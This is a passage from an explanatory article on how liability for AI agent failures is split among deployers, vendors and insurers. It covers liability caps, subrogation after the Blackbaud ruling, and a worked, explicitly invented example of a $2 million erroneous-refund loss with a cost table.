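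These promises are valuable because they can fall outside the cap on the vendor's liability. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, describes OpenAI's cap as the past twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. The exceptions it quotes include gross negligence, wilful misconduct and "indemnification obligations", meaning promises to cover another party's liability. So the vendor might pay the whole claim if an agent copies a photographer's picture into an advertisement, but might owe only a year's fees if the agent sends $2 million to the wrong people.

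There is a reasonable case for this difference. The vendor chose the training data, so it controls much of the copyright risk, and that risk is similar for many customers. But it can't control how much money each customer lets an agent handle, so a vendor with unlimited liability would have to charge cautious customers for the risks that reckless ones take. A customer can also easily limit its own loss by capping the agent's payments.

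The argument is weaker when the vendor causes the failure. If the vendor's update makes the agent misread invoices, no customer could have prevented the error. The exception for gross negligence might apply if the vendor knew about the fault and released the update anyway, but ordinary carelessness wouldn't be enough.

A large customer can negotiate for a higher cap, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warned in 2023 that some companies serving customers directly, perhaps including small British businesses, wouldn't have the power, access or capability to deal with risks from further up the AI supply chain. They can't inspect the model or make the vendor inspect it.

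A December 2025 study by the institute, based on legal analysis by the AWO agency, found that the law in England and Wales gives businesses and individuals "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). Seven months later, the UK taskforce concluded almost the opposite, that English law can deal with AI liability.

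The two partly address different questions. The taskforce asked whether legal principles can allocate responsibility for AI harms, and its main answer for companies in a supply chain is that they can do so by contract. That doesn't help a small firm whose vendor won't negotiate, and the firm may not do much better outside the contract. The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. It also thinks strict liability for defective products probably doesn't apply to pure software.

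A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re describes a similar imbalance. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* says the report found that courts and regulators generally treat AI as a tool and hold the deploying organisation responsible, while vendors cap their own liability in their standard terms. Honigman's *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts* says the report was published in association with MIT and Testudo. Testudo sells AI insurance, so it benefits if deployers worry about this imbalance, but the law firms describe vendor contracts similarly.

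Removing the caps wouldn't guarantee payment. According to CSIS, OpenAI's own insurance is reportedly limited to about $300 million. If a faulty model cost 1,000 deployers $2 million each, they would lose $2 billion in total, and a vendor with $300 million of insurance would have to pay most of that itself.

### Suing the vendor after the insurer has paid

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. The insurer takes over the insured's legal position, so it can recover only what the insured could have recovered. If the insured agreed to cap the other party's liability, the cap binds the insurer too.

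Subrogation could make insurance better for safety by moving the cost of a loss to the company that could have prevented it. A recent case about Blackbaud, a software company that stores donor records for schools and charities, shows how far insurers have got with subrogation. In 2020 an attacker spent several months in Blackbaud's systems, copied customers' data and demanded a ransom. Blackbaud told its clients that no personal information had been accessed and that they didn't need to do anything. It later disclosed that the attacker might have reached social security numbers and bank account details.

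The clients hired investigators and lawyers, notified donors and paid for credit monitoring. Travelers and three other insurers covered 97 of these clients. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (2026) records that Travelers sought the $1,558,086 it had paid, plus $550,000 in deductibles (retentions) that its customers had paid themselves. The other insurers had paid more than $600,000. Together, these sums average roughly $28,000 per client, too little for most of them to justify suing on their own.

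Blackbaud had promised in identical contracts to maintain commercially reasonable security and to give notice of a breach within 72 hours. The insurers alleged that it kept unencrypted data on obsolete servers, ignored an analyst's warnings and didn't require customers to use multi-factor authentication, which let the attacker get in with a customer's password. Travelers, which had cited a lack of multi-factor authentication to avoid paying ICS's claim, cited it here to argue that the vendor should pay.

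The trial court twice dismissed the insurers' case against Blackbaud because it wanted separate facts about each client's costs and legal duties, and a clearer link between those costs and a specific broken promise. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on 13 February 2026. It held that the insurers had said enough by identifying each client, the shared contract, the promises Blackbaud had allegedly broken and the similar costs that followed. The parties could explore the details later, when they exchanged evidence.

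Teppler and Davis (2026), in *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals A New Era For Cyberinsurance*, call this a landmark, though they admit that it reads like a "procedural correction". The second description is more accurate, because the court didn't decide that Blackbaud broke its contracts or owes the insurers anything. The insurers hadn't appealed the dismissal of their negligence claims, and the court noted that Blackbaud can still try to limit its damages through the caps in its contracts. The insurers reached this stage more than five years after the breach became public.

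The ruling could still matter for AI vendors because it lets insurers combine many small claims. Agent failures may suit this approach well, since one faulty update can affect thousands of deployers that signed the same standard terms. If 1,000 deployers each paid a vendor $120,000 a year and each lost $2 million, their insurers could together seek up to $120 million under a cap of twelve months' fees. That would be enough to concern a vendor, but it is only 6 percent of the $2 billion lost.

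An insurer would find it harder to prove a broken promise by an AI vendor than by Blackbaud. Blackbaud had made specific commitments about security, whereas a vendor that supplies its agent "as is" may have promised nothing about how often the agent is right. The insurer would have a better claim if the vendor had guaranteed a maximum error rate or promised to test each update.

Supply chains can also be longer. Claims Journal (2026) describes a dispute in which Zoll Medical had a contract with Fusion for email services, and Fusion had one with Barracuda, the company that suffered the breach. Similarly, a deployer often buys its agent from a software company that rents the model from a developer. If a fault in the model causes a loss, the deployer may have no contract with the developer, and the software company may have accepted a low cap on what it can recover from the developer.

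Contracts will probably change in response. A lawyer quoted by Law360 expects vendors to limit their liability or insurers' right to sue them. Another expects insurers to look harder at customers' contracts with service providers. An insurer could charge less when a vendor accepts a higher cap on its liability, which would give deployers a reason to ask for one. But a small deployer may have a vendor that insists on a waiver of subrogation and an insurer that refuses to accept one.

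### A $2 million refund error

An invented claim shows how these pieces fit together. A company sells tickets online for theatres and uses an AI agent to handle refunds. On its insurance application it says that a person approves every refund above $500. The vendor updates the agent, which starts refunding tickets for shows that went ahead as planned. By the time anyone notices, the losses are as follows:

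- $1.2 million of the theatres' ticket money, which the company has to replace
- $0.5 million of the company's own money
- $0.3 million for investigators to work out what happened

The company has a technology errors and omissions policy with a $250,000 retention. The theatres are its customers and lost money through its faulty service, so the insurer pays $1.2 million minus the retention, or $950,000. The insurer pays nothing towards the other two items because the policy covers only harm to customers.

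The company pays the vendor $10,000 a month, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. Assume that the vendor pays the full $120,000 and that the company keeps it. The company then bears:

$2,000,000 − $950,000 − $120,000 = $930,000

So even when a company's policy is valid, its insurer pays and its vendor accepts fault, the company still bears almost half of the loss. Most of that share consists of losses the policy was never meant to cover.

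The table shows other possible results. The cyber policy in the last two rows is a second policy with a $100,000 retention.

| What happens | Insurers pay | Vendor pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The errors and omissions insurer pays in full | $0.95 million | $0.12 million | $0.93 million |
| It reduces its payment to 80 percent, as under the UK rule | $0.76 million | $0.12 million | $1.12 million |
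| It rescinds the policy | $0 | $0.12 million | $1.88 million |
| The policy excludes AI | $0 | $0.12 million | $1.88 million |
| It pays in full, and a cyber policy covers the investigation | $1.15 million | $0.12 million | $0.73 million |
| It pays in full, and a cyber policy covers the investigation and the company's own money | $1.65 million | $0.12 million | $0.23 million |

The insurer could rescind the policy if investigators find that nobody was approving the refunds when the company applied for it. If it did, the company's share of the loss would double, and the company would have to pay its own lawyers if the theatres sued. It would normally get its premium back, which is likely to be small by comparison. If the company couldn't pay $1.88 million, the theatres would bear part of the loss.

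The UK-style result assumes that the false answer was an honest mistake and that the true answer would have raised the premium by 25 percent. It costs the company another $190,000, a much milder penalty than losing the policy for the same answer.

An AI exclusion as broad as Berkley's would leave the company in the same position as rescission would, even if staff had checked every large refund. But the company can at least find out about an exclusion before the loss, and perhaps limit how much the agent can refund. ISO's exclusions wouldn't change these figures, because they apply only to general liability policies.

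A system-failure clause in the cyber policy might help pay for the investigation, but most such clauses probably would not apply because there was no outage. The losses in the last two rows would be covered only if the clause treats wrong output as a system failure, and the loss in the final row also requires a clause that covers money the agent gave away. If the policy requires that the loss result "solely" from a failure of the company's own system, as Southwest's policy did for its outage, the insurer could dispute the claim by blaming the vendor's update.

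The errors and omissions insurer might claim the vendor's $120,000 through subrogation. If the insurer received the full amount, the company would bear $1.05 million. Many US states let the insured recover its whole loss before the insurer shares in any recovery, but a policy can sometimes override that rule.

### Who gains from preventing the error

The same figures show who has a reason to prevent the error. Suppose real human approval costs $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of this loss from 5 percent to 2 percent. That prevents $60,000 of expected loss a year, so the approval step is worth having. If the insurer pays as expected, the saving is divided like this:

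- The company saves $27,900.
- The insurer saves $28,500.
- The vendor saves $3,600.

The company would spend $40,000 on the approval step to save $27,900, so it needs a premium discount of at least $12,100 to break even. The insurer could give that discount and still gain. With an AI exclusion, the company would save $56,400, so it would pay for the approval step without a discount.

Suppose the company has promised the insurer human approval, and expects the insurer to rescind the policy if it finds out after a loss that staff weren't doing it. Without the approval step, the company's expected loss is 5 percent of $1.88 million, or $94,000 a year. With it, the expected loss is 2 percent of $930,000, or $18,600 a year. Keeping the promise therefore saves the company $75,400 a year, provided the staff who run the refund desk know about it.

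The vendor's $3,600 saving comes from a single customer. If 1,000 similar customers used the same agent, a better-tested update that reduced each customer's risk by the same amount would save the vendor $3.6 million a year, provided that customers or their insurers collected up to the cap. The update would prevent $60 million of expected losses.
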